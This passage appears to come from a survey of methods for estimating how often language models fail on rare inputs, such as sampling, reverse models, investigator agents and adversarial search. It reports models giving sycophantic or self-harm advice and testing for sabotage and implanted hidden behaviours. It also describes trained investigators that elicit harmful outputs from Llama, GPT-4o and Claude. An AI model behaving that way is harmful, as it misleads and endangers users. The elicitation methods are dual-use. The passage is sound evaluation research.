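Angell and colleagues also tested two failures that harmless questions can cause. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear, and *hallucination* means making up facts. They used 20 leading questions for each, including one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. The target models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the trait being tested. An answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50.

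The steering direction here is the difference between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. To get both kinds, the researchers gave the model either instructions that encourage the trait or ordinary instructions to be helpful. They then added the direction to the activations instead of removing it.

Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than invented answers. But Angell and colleagues had to choose questions that fail often enough for plain sampling to provide a reference rate. They point out that a typical harmless question has a negligible chance of getting a sycophantic or invented answer, so these tests don't show how well the method works on ordinary traffic.

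Steering requires access to the model's parameters, which the developers of most commercial models keep private. The tests covered only single questions to models that answer without intermediate reasoning. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the formula to reasoning models, where the importance weight has to include the probability of every reasoning token. A model may write thousands of reasoning tokens, so the importance weights could become extremely unequal unless the altered copy writes only a short part of the text.

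Longer conversations also require a simulated user, because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. BLOOM-WILT (2026) is a pipeline for finding rare behaviour in such conversations.

### Predicting which partial answers will fail

An evaluator can also intervene while the model is writing. *Sequential Monte Carlo* builds many answers in parallel and regularly selects which to continue. In *twisted* sequential Monte Carlo, the selection depends on a function called the *twist*, ψ, which assigns a number to every partial answer. The best twist is the probability that the target model will produce a failure if it continues from that partial answer. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this choice minimizes the variance but is generally intractable, so researchers have to design or learn an approximation.

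The basic version works as follows:

1. The target model adds one token to each of N partial answers.
2. Each partial answer gets a weight, which is its new twist divided by its previous one. The empty answer has a twist of 1.
3. The sampler records the average weight and draws N partial answers in proportion to their weights. Promising ones may get several copies, and others disappear.
4. At the last token, the judge's verdict (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) takes the place of the new twist.

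The estimate is the product of each step's average weight. If we multiply the weights along any one answer, the twists cancel and only the judge's verdict remains, so any positive twist gives an unbiased estimate. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on learning twists for rare events, makes the same point. A poor twist increases the variance, and the increase can be severe if the sampler discards nearly all the partial answers that would have failed.

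Suppose the chatbot has written "Take 50" and continues with "micrograms" 9,999 times in 10,000 and with "milligrams" once. If only "milligrams" leads to a dangerous answer, the best twist is one in 10,000 after "Take 50", 1 after "milligrams" and 0 after "micrograms". The sampler can also use the twist to choose the next token, by multiplying each token's probability by the value of the twist after that token. In this example it would always write "milligrams", and the answer would have an importance weight of one in 10,000. With the best twist, every sampled answer is a failure and the estimate is exact.

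A twist has to anticipate the end of the answer, because a harm score for the partial answer "Take 50" is the same whether or not the model is about to confuse the units. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that earlier work on language models looked at single tokens or a few steps ahead. They instead learn twists that predict the final outcome.

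One way to learn a twist is to train a classifier to distinguish states on the way to a failure from ordinary ones. *Foresight* shows that the log-odds from an ideal classifier equal the logarithm of the best twist plus a constant that doesn't affect the estimate. An evaluator could also calculate the failure probability directly from the classifier's output, but that estimate is biased if the classifier is miscalibrated, and it has no error bar. If the classifier is used as a twist instead, its mistakes affect only the variance of the estimate.

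Learning from failures is difficult when there are hardly any. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) combines twists with a series of levels like those in splitting.

### Copying and merging partial answers

All four researchers behind the multilevel method also worked on *weighted ensemble sampling*, which needs no learned twist. Liu and colleagues adapted it from physical simulations. The unaltered target model writes every token, and the method only decides how many copies of each partial answer to continue:

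1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the target model extend each answer by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups that should have similar chances of ending in failure.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill a group's places by drawing from its members in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are nearly complete, then let the model finish them. The estimate is the total weight of the failures.

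Suppose that, out of 1,000 partial answers, 990 contain nothing unusual and ten mention milligrams. Each group now gets 500 places. The ordinary group has a total weight of 0.99, or 0.00198 per member, and the milligram group has a total weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 per member. If one in 100 of the milligram answers turns out to be dangerous, the evaluator finds about five failures with a total weight of 0.0001. Plain sampling would give the same failure rate on average, but with 1,000 answers it would usually find no failures.

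Unlike the splitting methods in the previous section, which discard everything below a level, weighted ensemble sampling keeps some members of each group, so an answer that looks ordinary at first can still lead to a failure. The model continues each copy at random, so the copies differ without artificial changes, though they share the same beginning.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups. The variance is smallest when the partial answers in each group have similar chances of eventually failing. The best twist is this same chance, but here the evaluator only has to sort partial answers by it, without knowing its value.

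Liu and colleagues first tried sorting partial answers by the harm score of the text so far. This score means little after only a few tokens, so they also tried grouping partial answers with similar *internal representations*, which are the model's activations for each token. This version switched to the harm score later.

They tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. Given the start of a story about a girl and a mysterious cabinet, the model wrote another 20 tokens, and a classifier scored them for toxicity. In about a million plain samples, the failure rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method could then use 14,336 samples in each of 40 runs. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the method of Angell and colleagues used 10,240 of these samples to train their proposals.

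| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs with zero estimate | Failures among final samples | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 44.7% | 0.47 |
| Altered copy | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 45.0% | 0.63 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
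| Weighted ensemble, representations then harm score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

The gain is the number of plain samples that would give the same precision, divided by the number the method used. Liu and colleagues report it only for weighted ensemble sampling. The first two figures in that column come from the same calculation, applied to the other methods.

Weighted ensemble sampling guided by internal representations estimated the failure rate about as well as plain sampling with twice as many samples. Guided by the harm score alone, it did worse than plain sampling, even though 97% of its final samples were failures. Most of these failures probably began with copies of the same few openings, which would explain why they added so little information.

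A gain of about two is small for an event this rare. Plain sampling with the same budget would return zero in about 84% of runs, compared with 3% for the best weighted ensemble. But the standard deviation of that ensemble's estimates is still 1.6 times the true rate, so many of its nonzero estimates are also poor. The gain also depended on which internal representation Liu and colleagues used, and two others in the same comparison gave gains of 2.02 and 1.01. An evaluator has to choose a representation without knowing which will work best.

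The mean estimates don't show which method is most accurate, because the reference rate rests on only 13 failures and has a relative error of about 28%, while the estimates differ from it by as little as 4%. The two trained methods are at a disadvantage mostly because of the compute used for training. If only the 4,096 samples behind each estimate are counted, the gain is about 1.6 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and about 2.2 for the altered copy. An evaluator who wanted many more samples for the same prompt could spread the training compute over all of them.

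Liu and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on StrongREJECT requests, with a budget of 1,024 samples per run. Their main results for Llama cover three categories, with plain failure rates of 2.6% for disinformation, 3.8% for hate and harassment, and 0.25% for illegal goods. The weighted ensemble guided by representations came closest to the plain rate in all three, with errors of 14% to 26%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo had errors of 54% to 100%.

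These failures are not rare. For disinformation, plain sampling with 1,024 answers would have a standard error of about 0.50 percentage points, compared with a spread of 0.52 for the weighted ensemble. For hate and harassment, plain sampling would have been more precise (0.60 against 0.76). The weighted ensemble had a clear advantage only for illegal goods, the rarest category (0.07 against 0.16). Each result comes from only five runs, which is too few to measure the spread well, but the pattern fits a method that starts to help when failures are rare.

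Weighted ensemble sampling took less time than the trained methods, and its samples remain usable if the evaluator later changes the definition of a failure. Using internal representations to guide the sampling requires access to the model's internals. The version that uses only the harm score works without that access, but it did worse than plain sampling on the rare event.

### Rewriting the end of an answer

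Dorman and colleagues start from a complete answer and repeatedly rewrite its ending. Their method, *transition path sampling*, comes from molecular simulation. They applied it to TinyStories-8M, an even smaller model, with one main prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest and completions of 100 tokens.

Instead of safety failures, they studied two quantities that a program can compute exactly. One was the probability of the whole completion. The other was the Automated Readability Index (ARI), which estimates the age a reader needs to be to understand a text:

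ARI = 4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43

A score of 1 corresponds to children of five or six, and 14 to university students. Because the model is supposed to write for small children, Dorman and colleagues treat a high score as an example of unwanted behaviour.

To make extreme scores more common, they sample from a *tilted* distribution:

G(y) ∝ M(y | x) · exp(−λ · s(y))

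Here s(y) is the score of the completion and λ is the strength of the bias. A negative λ favours high scores. At each step, the sampler cuts the current text at a random position and lets the model write a new ending. It then applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Since the model itself wrote the new ending, the probabilities of the two endings cancel out of the rule, and the chance of accepting the change is

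min(1, exp(λ · (s_old − s_new)))

With λ = −1, the method always accepts a rise in the score from 8 to 10 and accepts a fall from 10 to 8 with a probability of 14%. This basic version therefore needs only the model's completions, not token probabilities. An evaluator can run it through a commercial interface if the interface lets the model continue a text from a chosen point.

Dorman and colleagues increased the bias in ten stages towards high scores, and did the same towards low scores. This gives a set of samples for each value of λ, all with different distortions. To combine them, they used the *multistate Bennett acceptance ratio* (MBAR), which treats all the samples as draws from one large mixture. The weight of a completion is

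w(y) = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ · exp(−λⱼ · s(y)) / Zⱼ]

where αⱼ is the share of samples with bias λⱼ, and Zⱼ is the unknown constant that makes the tilted probabilities sum to one. Each Zⱼ is itself an average that the same samples can estimate, so MBAR finds all the constants by solving a set of equations together. This works only if samples from neighbouring biases overlap. Dorman and colleagues also included 200,000 plain completions.

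They compared the result with 4.2 million plain completions. Each method generated about 400 million tokens per quantity. Plain sampling produced few or no completions with extreme scores, while transition path sampling covered the whole range and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower. In the tails, its confidence intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates.

Those intervals don't capture every error. When Dorman and colleagues compared the full runs with the first half of each, some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but could change substantially with longer runs. Plain sampling can't check the estimates because it found nothing in those tails.

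The texts that the formula rated hardest to read were repetitive rather than sophisticated. In one, the name of the rhinoceros's friend turns into dozens of repetitions of the syllable "ru", which the formula counts as one very long word. The model gives such texts a surprisingly high probability because repetition, once started, is likely to continue. The sampler found real and rare behaviour, but a developer who wanted to know how often the model writes above a child's level would have to exclude it.

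The compute required also limits the method. Dorman and colleagues needed roughly a billion tokens for their main results on one prompt. They point out that Google processes about 10¹⁵ tokens a month, so the same analysis of its Gemini model would use only a few seconds of the company's total capacity. But a test set of 1,000 prompts would need about 1,000 times as many tokens, unless some of the computation could be reused across prompts.

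Transition path sampling also depends on a score that changes gradually. If nearly every answer has a harm score of zero, the acceptance rule treats them all alike and doesn't guide the sampler toward failures. Dorman and colleagues recommend building a smoother score that correlates with the failure, for example with help from experts or a model trained to score answers. Even an informative score may not be enough. Yang and colleagues report cases in which a random walk guided by a score failed, but their own method, which makes failures more common by changing the model's weights, could still produce an estimate.

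## Searching from the failure side

Dorman and colleagues could rewrite an answer only because they already had the prompt. In failure-side search, we start with the answer, or a description of it, and look for prompts that could have led to it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for working back from an effect to its possible causes, gives the probability of each input. For a failing answer y,

P(x | y) = D(x) · M(y | x) / Σ D(x′) · M(y | x′)

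where the sum runs over all inputs x′. The denominator is the same for every input, so the probability of an input is proportional to how plausible it is times how likely it is to produce the answer. For failures of any kind, the query risk Q(x) replaces M(y | x), and the result is D(x) · Q(x)/p, the share of all failures that x causes.

Suppose only three questions ever lead a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose:

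| Question | Share of all questions, D(x) | Query risk, Q(x) | Share of dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual dose of a thyroid medicine | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 83% |
| The same, with a rare abbreviation for micrograms | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 | 17% |
| A contrived request to repeat a dangerous dose | 1 in a trillion | 99 in 100 | 0.008% |

A search for the most reliable trigger would find the contrived request, but blocking that request would prevent only about one in 12,000 dangerous answers. The ordinary question causes five in six of the dangerous answers, yet a tester who asked it 1,000 times would have only a 1% chance of seeing one.

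### Reverse language models

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A *reverse language model* predicts each token from the tokens after it, so the probability of a text t₁ … tₙ is

P(t₁ … tₙ) = Π P(tᵢ | tᵢ₊₁ … tₙ)

Given an answer, the reverse model writes a question that might have preceded it, starting with the question's last token. *BayesPrompt* (2026), which uses a reverse model to look for readable prompts, explains that it is a separate model trained on text with the tokens in reverse order, not an ordinary model run backwards. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* (Pfau et al., 2023) had already used a reverse model to find inputs, and *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) cites it as earlier work.

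A reverse model can learn from its training data how likely each question is given an answer. If the questions come from the reference distribution and the answers from the target model, each pair (x, y) appears with probability D(x) · M(y | x). Among the pairs with answer y, the questions therefore occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, and an ideal reverse model would reproduce them.

A reverse model trained on human writing learns what people tend to write before a sentence like y, which may differ from what makes the target model write it. *PTP* (2026) avoids this problem by training its reverse model only on text generated by the target, without access to the target's internals. But that text may not contain questions in realistic proportions, which the evaluator still needs.

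The other difficulty is that the failure is rare. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a million training pairs contain about one example. The reverse model has to generalise from safe answers, so it would probably generate ordinary dosage questions when given a dangerous dose. It has little chance to learn that one odd abbreviation makes the mistake far more likely.

*LEDOM* (2025), a general-purpose reverse language model, can write a plausible beginning for a known outcome, such as equations that lead to a given number. It also produced harmful text from a prompt that would trigger an ordinary model's safeguards, because existing safety training doesn't carry over to writing in reverse. Evaluators who use such a model therefore have to screen the questions it writes as well as the target's answers.

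### Training a model to find prompts

Reverse models learn from text, without feedback on whether the prompts they suggest work. An *investigator agent* is a language model that writes prompts for the target and does learn from the results. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigators for two tasks. In *string elicitation*, the investigator tries to make the target produce an exact text. In *rubric elicitation*, it tries to get an answer that meets a description, as judged by a second model. The main target was Llama-3.1 8B, and the investigators were fine-tuned versions of the same model.

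For an answer y, the investigator I(x | y) writes prompts x and tries to maximise the average of

log M(y | x) + β₂ · log M(x) − β₁ · log I(x | y)

The first term rewards prompts that make the answer likely. The second rewards fluent prompts, where M(x) is the probability that the target model would itself write the prompt as ordinary text. The third rewards variety, because it penalises an investigator that puts most of its probability on a few prompts. The best possible investigator satisfies

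I(x | y) ∝ [M(y | x) · M(x)^β₂]^(1/β₁)

If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, this is Bayes' rule with M(x) in place of D(x). In one experiment, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. The exponent of M(x) is then one sixth, so a prompt that is a million times less plausible than another, but works equally well, appears only ten times less often. The investigators write more fluent prompts than this formula implies because they start as ordinary language models.

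The training has three steps:

1. Collect prompts, record the target's answers, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. This makes it a kind of reverse model, though it still writes from left to right.
2. Let the investigator write several prompts for each desired answer, compare them in pairs, and train it to prefer the one that makes the answer more likely.
3. Repeat step 2 with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would write, then combine the versions.

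Li and colleagues added the third step because investigators often settled on one trick, such as telling the target to repeat the desired text. They tested the steps on 4,096 texts that the target had written as continuations of web pages, so at least one working prompt existed for each. Step 2 improved the average score but reduced the entropy of the prompts, a measure of their variety, from 0.90 to 0.40. After three rounds of step 3, the combined investigator's prompts had an entropy of 1.43, and its best prompts also scored higher than those from step 2 alone.

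The researchers then tried to elicit harmful output using AdvBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models, with 574 exact sentences and 50 harmful requests. For each, the investigator wrote 25 prompts and the researchers took the best. They trained the investigator on Llama-3.1 8B and reused its prompts on the other models.

| Target model | Exact sentences | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, synthetic data in step 1 |
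|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, as system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, as user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The last column shows the results when Li and colleagues replaced WildChat, the collection of real conversations normally used in step 1, with an entirely synthetic dataset. The prompts still worked on the Llama models but hardly ever on the commercial models, which date from 2024. WildChat may include attacks written by people, so the investigators may have learned much of what worked on the commercial models from human attackers.

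For rubric elicitation, training an investigator to write prompts directly from a description worked poorly. Li and colleagues instead trained one model to write an answer that fits the description and another to find a prompt for that answer. Together, the two models would sample from the failure distribution if the first drew answers in the proportions in which they occur among real failures and the second drew prompts according to Bayes' rule. But the first model learns to write answers that fit the description, and the target may hardly ever give those answers to real questions.

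With 25 prompts per description, the investigators elicited 85% of 3,600 common misconceptions and 81% of 3,804 abnormal behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual. Step 1 alone reached 82% and 76%. For the harmful requests, which the target had been trained to refuse, step 1 reached only 42%, and step 2 raised this to at least 98%.

A high success rate over 25 prompts can also come from a low success rate per prompt. If each prompt has an independent 7.4% chance of working, at least one of 25 works 85% of the time.

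### The propensity bound

Step 2 depends on comparing prompts. In string elicitation, the target's token probabilities show which prompt came closest, even if none of them works. But a described behaviour has no single answer whose probability the evaluator could compute. If the evaluator samples answers and the behaviour appears once in 100,000 answers, a batch of 64 prompts with one answer each contains no success 99.94% of the time. All prompts then get the same score, so the investigator learns nothing from comparing them.

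Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) with the *propensity bound*, or PRBO. The Transluce summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes the bound as a lower limit on how often and how much a model's answers satisfy a description. Schwettmann (2025) explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the answers come from a separate proposal model, which gives the investigator a smoother reward.

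The bound follows from importance sampling. Let G(y | x) be a proposal model that often shows the behaviour, like the altered copy that Angell and colleagues used. Suppose first that G generates only failures.

1. The importance weight of an answer is w = M(y | x)/G(y | x). Averaged over answers from G, it equals the target's total probability of writing any of the failures that G can write.
2. There may be other failures that G never writes, so this average is at most Q(x).
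3. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

log Q(x) ≥ average of [log M(y | x) − log G(y | x)]

For example, suppose the chatbot gives one of two dangerous answers to the thyroid question, the first with probability 8 in a million and the second with probability 2 in a million. The proposal model gives each answer half the time, so the weights are 16 in a million and 4 in a million. Importance sampling averages them and gets 10 in a million, the true query risk. The bound uses their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 8 in a million. If the proposal model gave the first answer four times as often as the second, both weights would be 10 in a million and the bound would be exact.

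A proposal that never produces the first answer would give a bound of 2 in a million, which is too low to be a good estimate but is still a correct lower limit. However, the guarantee applies to the exact average over the proposal's answers, and an average over a small sample can be too high.

A real proposal model also writes harmless answers. If harmless answers counted as zero, their logarithm would be minus infinity and the bound would be useless. The PRBO therefore uses a graded score from a judge. In the form restated by Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, it averages the judge's score s, multiplied by a constant λ, together with the two log-probabilities:

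B(x) = average over answers from G of [λ · s(x, y) + log M(y | x) − log G(y | x)]

The same reasoning shows that B(x) is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(λ · s) over the target's own answers. This quantity rises if the target shows the behaviour more often, and also if it shows it more strongly. To turn the bound into a probability, suppose the judge gives failures a score of 1 and everything else 0. The average of exp(λ · s) is then 1 + Q(x) · (e^λ − 1), so

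Q(x) ≥ (e^B(x) − 1) / (e^λ − 1)

In the example with two equally frequent dangerous answers, λ = 20 gives B = 8.3 and a lower limit of 8 in a million, as before. With λ = 10, B is −1.7 and the limit is negative, so the evaluator learns nothing from it about the query risk.

Even then, B can guide the search. If rewording a prompt raises the probability of the proposal's answers from one in a billion to one in 10 million, B rises by about 4.6. A test that counted successes would almost certainly find none with either wording.

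The bound can be very loose for long answers. When the proposal produces only failures, the gap in log probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the proposal and the target's distribution over failures, which adds up over the tokens. An average difference of 0.1 per token makes the bound for a 300-token answer too low by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The evaluator also needs the target's probability for text that another model wrote, which commercial interfaces often don't provide.

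Transluce tested open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Its investigators wrote realistic, ordinary-seeming prompts, and some models responded by encouraging self-harm. In an example Schwettmann describes, the investigator posed as an anxious and depressed user, and a Qwen model recommended a specific form of self-injury.

Burzyński and colleagues later found that investigators trained with the bound mostly failed when they had to learn a single difficult behaviour, but did better than those trained with two other methods when they learned several behaviours together.

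### Strings, descriptions and incidents

How the evaluator specifies the failure determines what a failure-side search can find. An exact string is the easiest to check, since a program can compare two texts without a judge. But if the evaluator searches for "Take 50 milligrams", an answer that recommends "50 mg" doesn't count, although it is just as dangerous. A search for one wording may therefore miss most of the questions that lead to the same mistake. It may also find questions that make the target quote the sentence, for example in a warning against that dose.

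A description such as "recommends a dose that could injure the patient" covers every wording of that failure. *SURF*, a tool introduced in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), starts from a description and searches over attributes of prompts instead of complete texts. It repeatedly shifts probability towards combinations of attributes that lead to the failure, much as the cross-entropy method does, and returns varied examples. It needs no access to the target's internals. *Chunky Post-Training* reports that frontier models often apply a learned behaviour in the wrong context, for example by contradicting a user without reason.

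Anthropic takes a similar approach with Bloom, a 2025 tool that generates test scenarios from a described behaviour. Its researchers needed only a few days to develop tests of four behaviours, including sycophancy towards users with delusions and sabotage over a long task. They ran the tests on 16 models. A description lets evaluators test many models quickly, but it leaves out everything that its author didn't think to include. A judge also has to decide which responses match the description, and investigators can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

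An evaluator can start from a real incident. Suppose a hospital reports that a patient took a dangerous dose on the chatbot's advice. If the conversation is in the logs, the evaluator can repeat the user's question thousands of times to measure its query risk. If only the answer has survived, a reverse model such as PTP's can suggest possible questions, but several may fit equally well.

Incidents also provide some evidence about frequency. One failure in a million messages gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 0.03 to 5.6 per million. This assumes that someone noticed every failure, which is unlikely for dangerous doses. Patients who recover, or never connect their symptoms with the advice, don't report anything. Reported incidents therefore over-represent failures that are easy to recognise. They also leave out failures that haven't happened yet.

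### From found prompts to real traffic

A prompt may read naturally even if no user would send it, such as a line from a novel given to a medical chatbot. Li and colleagues judged fluency by M(x), the probability of the prompt as text, but the failure rate depends on D(x), how often users send it.

Even a common question is rarely asked in exactly the same words. If each word has a one-in-ten chance of following the words before it, a 20-word question has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A single found prompt therefore contributes almost nothing to the failure rate, whatever its query risk. The evaluator has to find out which similar questions also fail and how often users ask them in total. Transluce has begun to vary the features of found prompts systematically to see which features affect the answer. If the thyroid question fails only when the user mentions a particular brand, the evaluator can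 check how often that brand appears in the logs.

Schwettmann says that investigators learn which situations may trigger a behaviour, but not how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring the behaviour directly in user data where available, and otherwise building realistic simulations of users to compare models.

Bloom's results need the same caution. Its *elicitation rate* is the share of test conversations that the judge scores at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. Scenarios like those in the test might make up one in 100 real conversations or one in a billion, so for a model with a rate of 40%, their contribution to the failure rate could be anywhere from four in 1,000 to four in 10 billion. Comparing two models on the same scenarios is more informative, but the model that does better on them could still do worse in actual use.

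Failures that nobody has described are harder to search for. According to *Chunky Post-Training*, developers usually see the full range of failures only after deployment, when many different users have tried the system. *AuditBench* (2026) tests open-ended search on 56 models in which researchers had implanted hidden behaviours. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to discover these behaviours, making 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. Some tools sampled the target model's text in unusual formats, and others read or changed its activations. Tools that produced relevant evidence didn't always help, because the agent still had to recognise what the evidence meant.

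An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence that a failure is rare. In the single-behaviour tests by Burzyński and colleagues, investigators trained with the propensity bound often found no working prompts for a target when investigators trained differently did. The rule of three gives no upper bound after such a search, because an investigator doesn't draw its prompts independently from the reference distribution.

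## Using both searches together

An evaluator can use the prompts an investigator finds to improve or check a sampler that estimates the failure rate, though the prompts themselves don't give that rate. A single search can also combine both directions by changing the question and the answer at the same time.

### Changing the question and the answer together

A search over questions alone gets little guidance until a question produces a failure. If the evaluator chooses one dangerous answer in advance, that answer's probability guides the search, which then ignores every other dangerous answer.

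Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, let both texts vary. Their search looks for a prompt x and an output y that maximise

φ(x, y) + λ · log M(y | x)

The score φ measures how well the pair fits the description of the failure, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic output. The other term measures how likely the model is to write that output, y, and λ sets the term's weight. The prompt and the output both start as random tokens. The search succeeds when φ is high enough and y is the model's actual output at temperature 0.

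The algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time. Testing every possible replacement would take one model run per token in the vocabulary, so ARCA ranks the replacements with an approximation and tests only the best few. Earlier methods ranked them using only gradients, but the gradient at an output token reflects only how that token affects later ones, not how likely the token itself is. ARCA gets that probability directly from the model and uses gradients to estimate the effect on later tokens.

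Jones and colleagues tested GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both very small by current standards. ARCA reliably found harmless prompts with toxic outputs at every length they tried, while AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient method, never found one. But AutoPrompt also varied both texts, so the comparison supports ARCA's better ranking rather than joint search. The case for joint search over prompt-only search depends on the argument about guidance.

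ARCA still outperformed AutoPrompt when the researchers fixed the output in advance. For three-token toxic texts on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs and AutoPrompt in 29%, counting only texts that at least one run elicited. Of 100 prompts that had produced toxic outputs from GPT-2, about 20 also did so on GPT-3.

Many of the prompts were gibberish. Jones and colleagues got more readable ones by rewarding fluency and keeping the opening words fixed. They also had to replace neural toxicity classifiers with a simple score for each token, because the search found texts that these classifiers labeled incorrectly.

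The search could in principle aim for the most likely failure. If φ were log D(x) for failing pairs and minus infinity for all others, with λ = 1, the objective for a failing pair would be log(D(x) · M(y | x)), so the most probable failing pair would score highest. But that pair is only one failure, and its probability may be a tiny part of p.

### Working back from a failure in a cheap simulator

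Some failures happen only after a long series of events, and a search that starts at the beginning has to find every event in the series. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) start the search near the end of the series instead.

*Adaptive stress testing* trains an agent by reinforcement learning to control the surroundings of the system under test, such as a pedestrian's movements and the noise in a car's sensors. The agent's reward at each step is the log probability of what it does, and a run without a failure gets an infinite penalty. The best possible run is therefore the most likely failure. Finding one can take thousands of runs, which is expensive in an accurate simulator. Koren and colleagues reduce the cost with the *backward algorithm*:

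1. Train the agent in a cheap, simplified simulator until it causes a failure.
2. Replay its actions in the accurate simulator and record the situation at each step.
3. Start the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of this recording, and train the agent to cause a failure from there.
4. After a success, move the start four steps earlier. If the agent runs out of attempts, move the start back anyway.
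5. Continue until the agent can cause a failure from the beginning. If five moves in a row bring no success, discard the recording as an error of the cheap simulator.

Near the end of the recording, the car and the pedestrian are already close together, so the agent has little left to learn. Each earlier start adds only a few steps to what it can already do. The agent may also depart from the recording, so a recorded failure that doesn't quite happen in the accurate simulator can lead to a similar one that does.

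In the tests, a car approached a crossing at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian stepped into the road. The table compares the backward algorithm with a search that used only the accurate simulator.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, working back | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
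| Numbers rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| No filter for noisy position measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| No detailed lidar model | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

Working backward took between 4.7% and 44.1% as many steps in the accurate simulator. Reusing the agent from the less accurate simulator, instead of training a new one, reduced the step counts in the first three trials to 15,230, 2,840 and 2,750. In other trials, the reused agent never found a failure, but a new one did.

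If steps in the fast simulator count as much as steps in the accurate one, the method took fewer steps in total than the direct search in only one of the four cases. In the case without a filter, it saves time only if a fast step takes less than about 23% as long as an accurate one. The difference in speed can be much larger than that in practice. On NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At DriveSim's speed, the 265,450 fast steps that came before would have taken about 27 days. Koren and colleagues give one figure per method, so it isn't clear how much the savings vary between runs.

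An evaluator could use the same method on long conversations with a chatbot. Suppose a small model recommends a dangerous dose after 20 exchanges. The evaluator would replay the first 18 to the full chatbot, search for user messages that still lead to the failure, and then repeat the search from earlier points in the conversation. The small model wrote the replayed replies, and the full chatbot might never write them. The failure is therefore confirmed only when it occurs in a conversation that starts from the first message, with the full chatbot writing every reply.

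The method finds failures but doesn't estimate their probability. Koren and colleagues warn that it biases the search towards failures that also exist in the simulator that needs less compute, so using it to compute the total failure probability could seriously underestimate that probability.

### Seeding a sampler with known failures

Importance sampling can use the failures found by search to estimate how often failures occur. Corso and colleagues note that importance sampling needs many examples of failures to learn a good proposal, and that other search methods can in principle supply them. The evaluator builds a proposal around the known failures, draws new samples from it, and weights them as before.

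This example uses the three questions from the previous section and again assumes that no others lead to a dangerous dose. The evaluator draws each question 1,000 times. The answers to the thyroid question come from the altered copy described earlier, which makes every dangerous answer 10,000 times as likely. Each weight corrects for the altered frequency of the question. For the thyroid question, the weight also corrects for the use of the altered copy.

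| Question | Dangerous answers in 1,000 | Weight of each | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual dose of a thyroid medicine | 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The same, with a rare abbreviation | 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A contrived request | 990 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 × 10⁻⁸ |

The raw count is 1,110 dangerous answers out of 3,000, or 37%. The weighted estimate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 83 million, which is the true rate. The raw percentage depends mostly on how the evaluator divided the draws, and would have been 99% if every draw had used the contrived request. The raw count also gives the wrong priorities, because the contrived request accounts for 89% of the dangerous answers in the test but less than a hundredth of a percent of those in real use.

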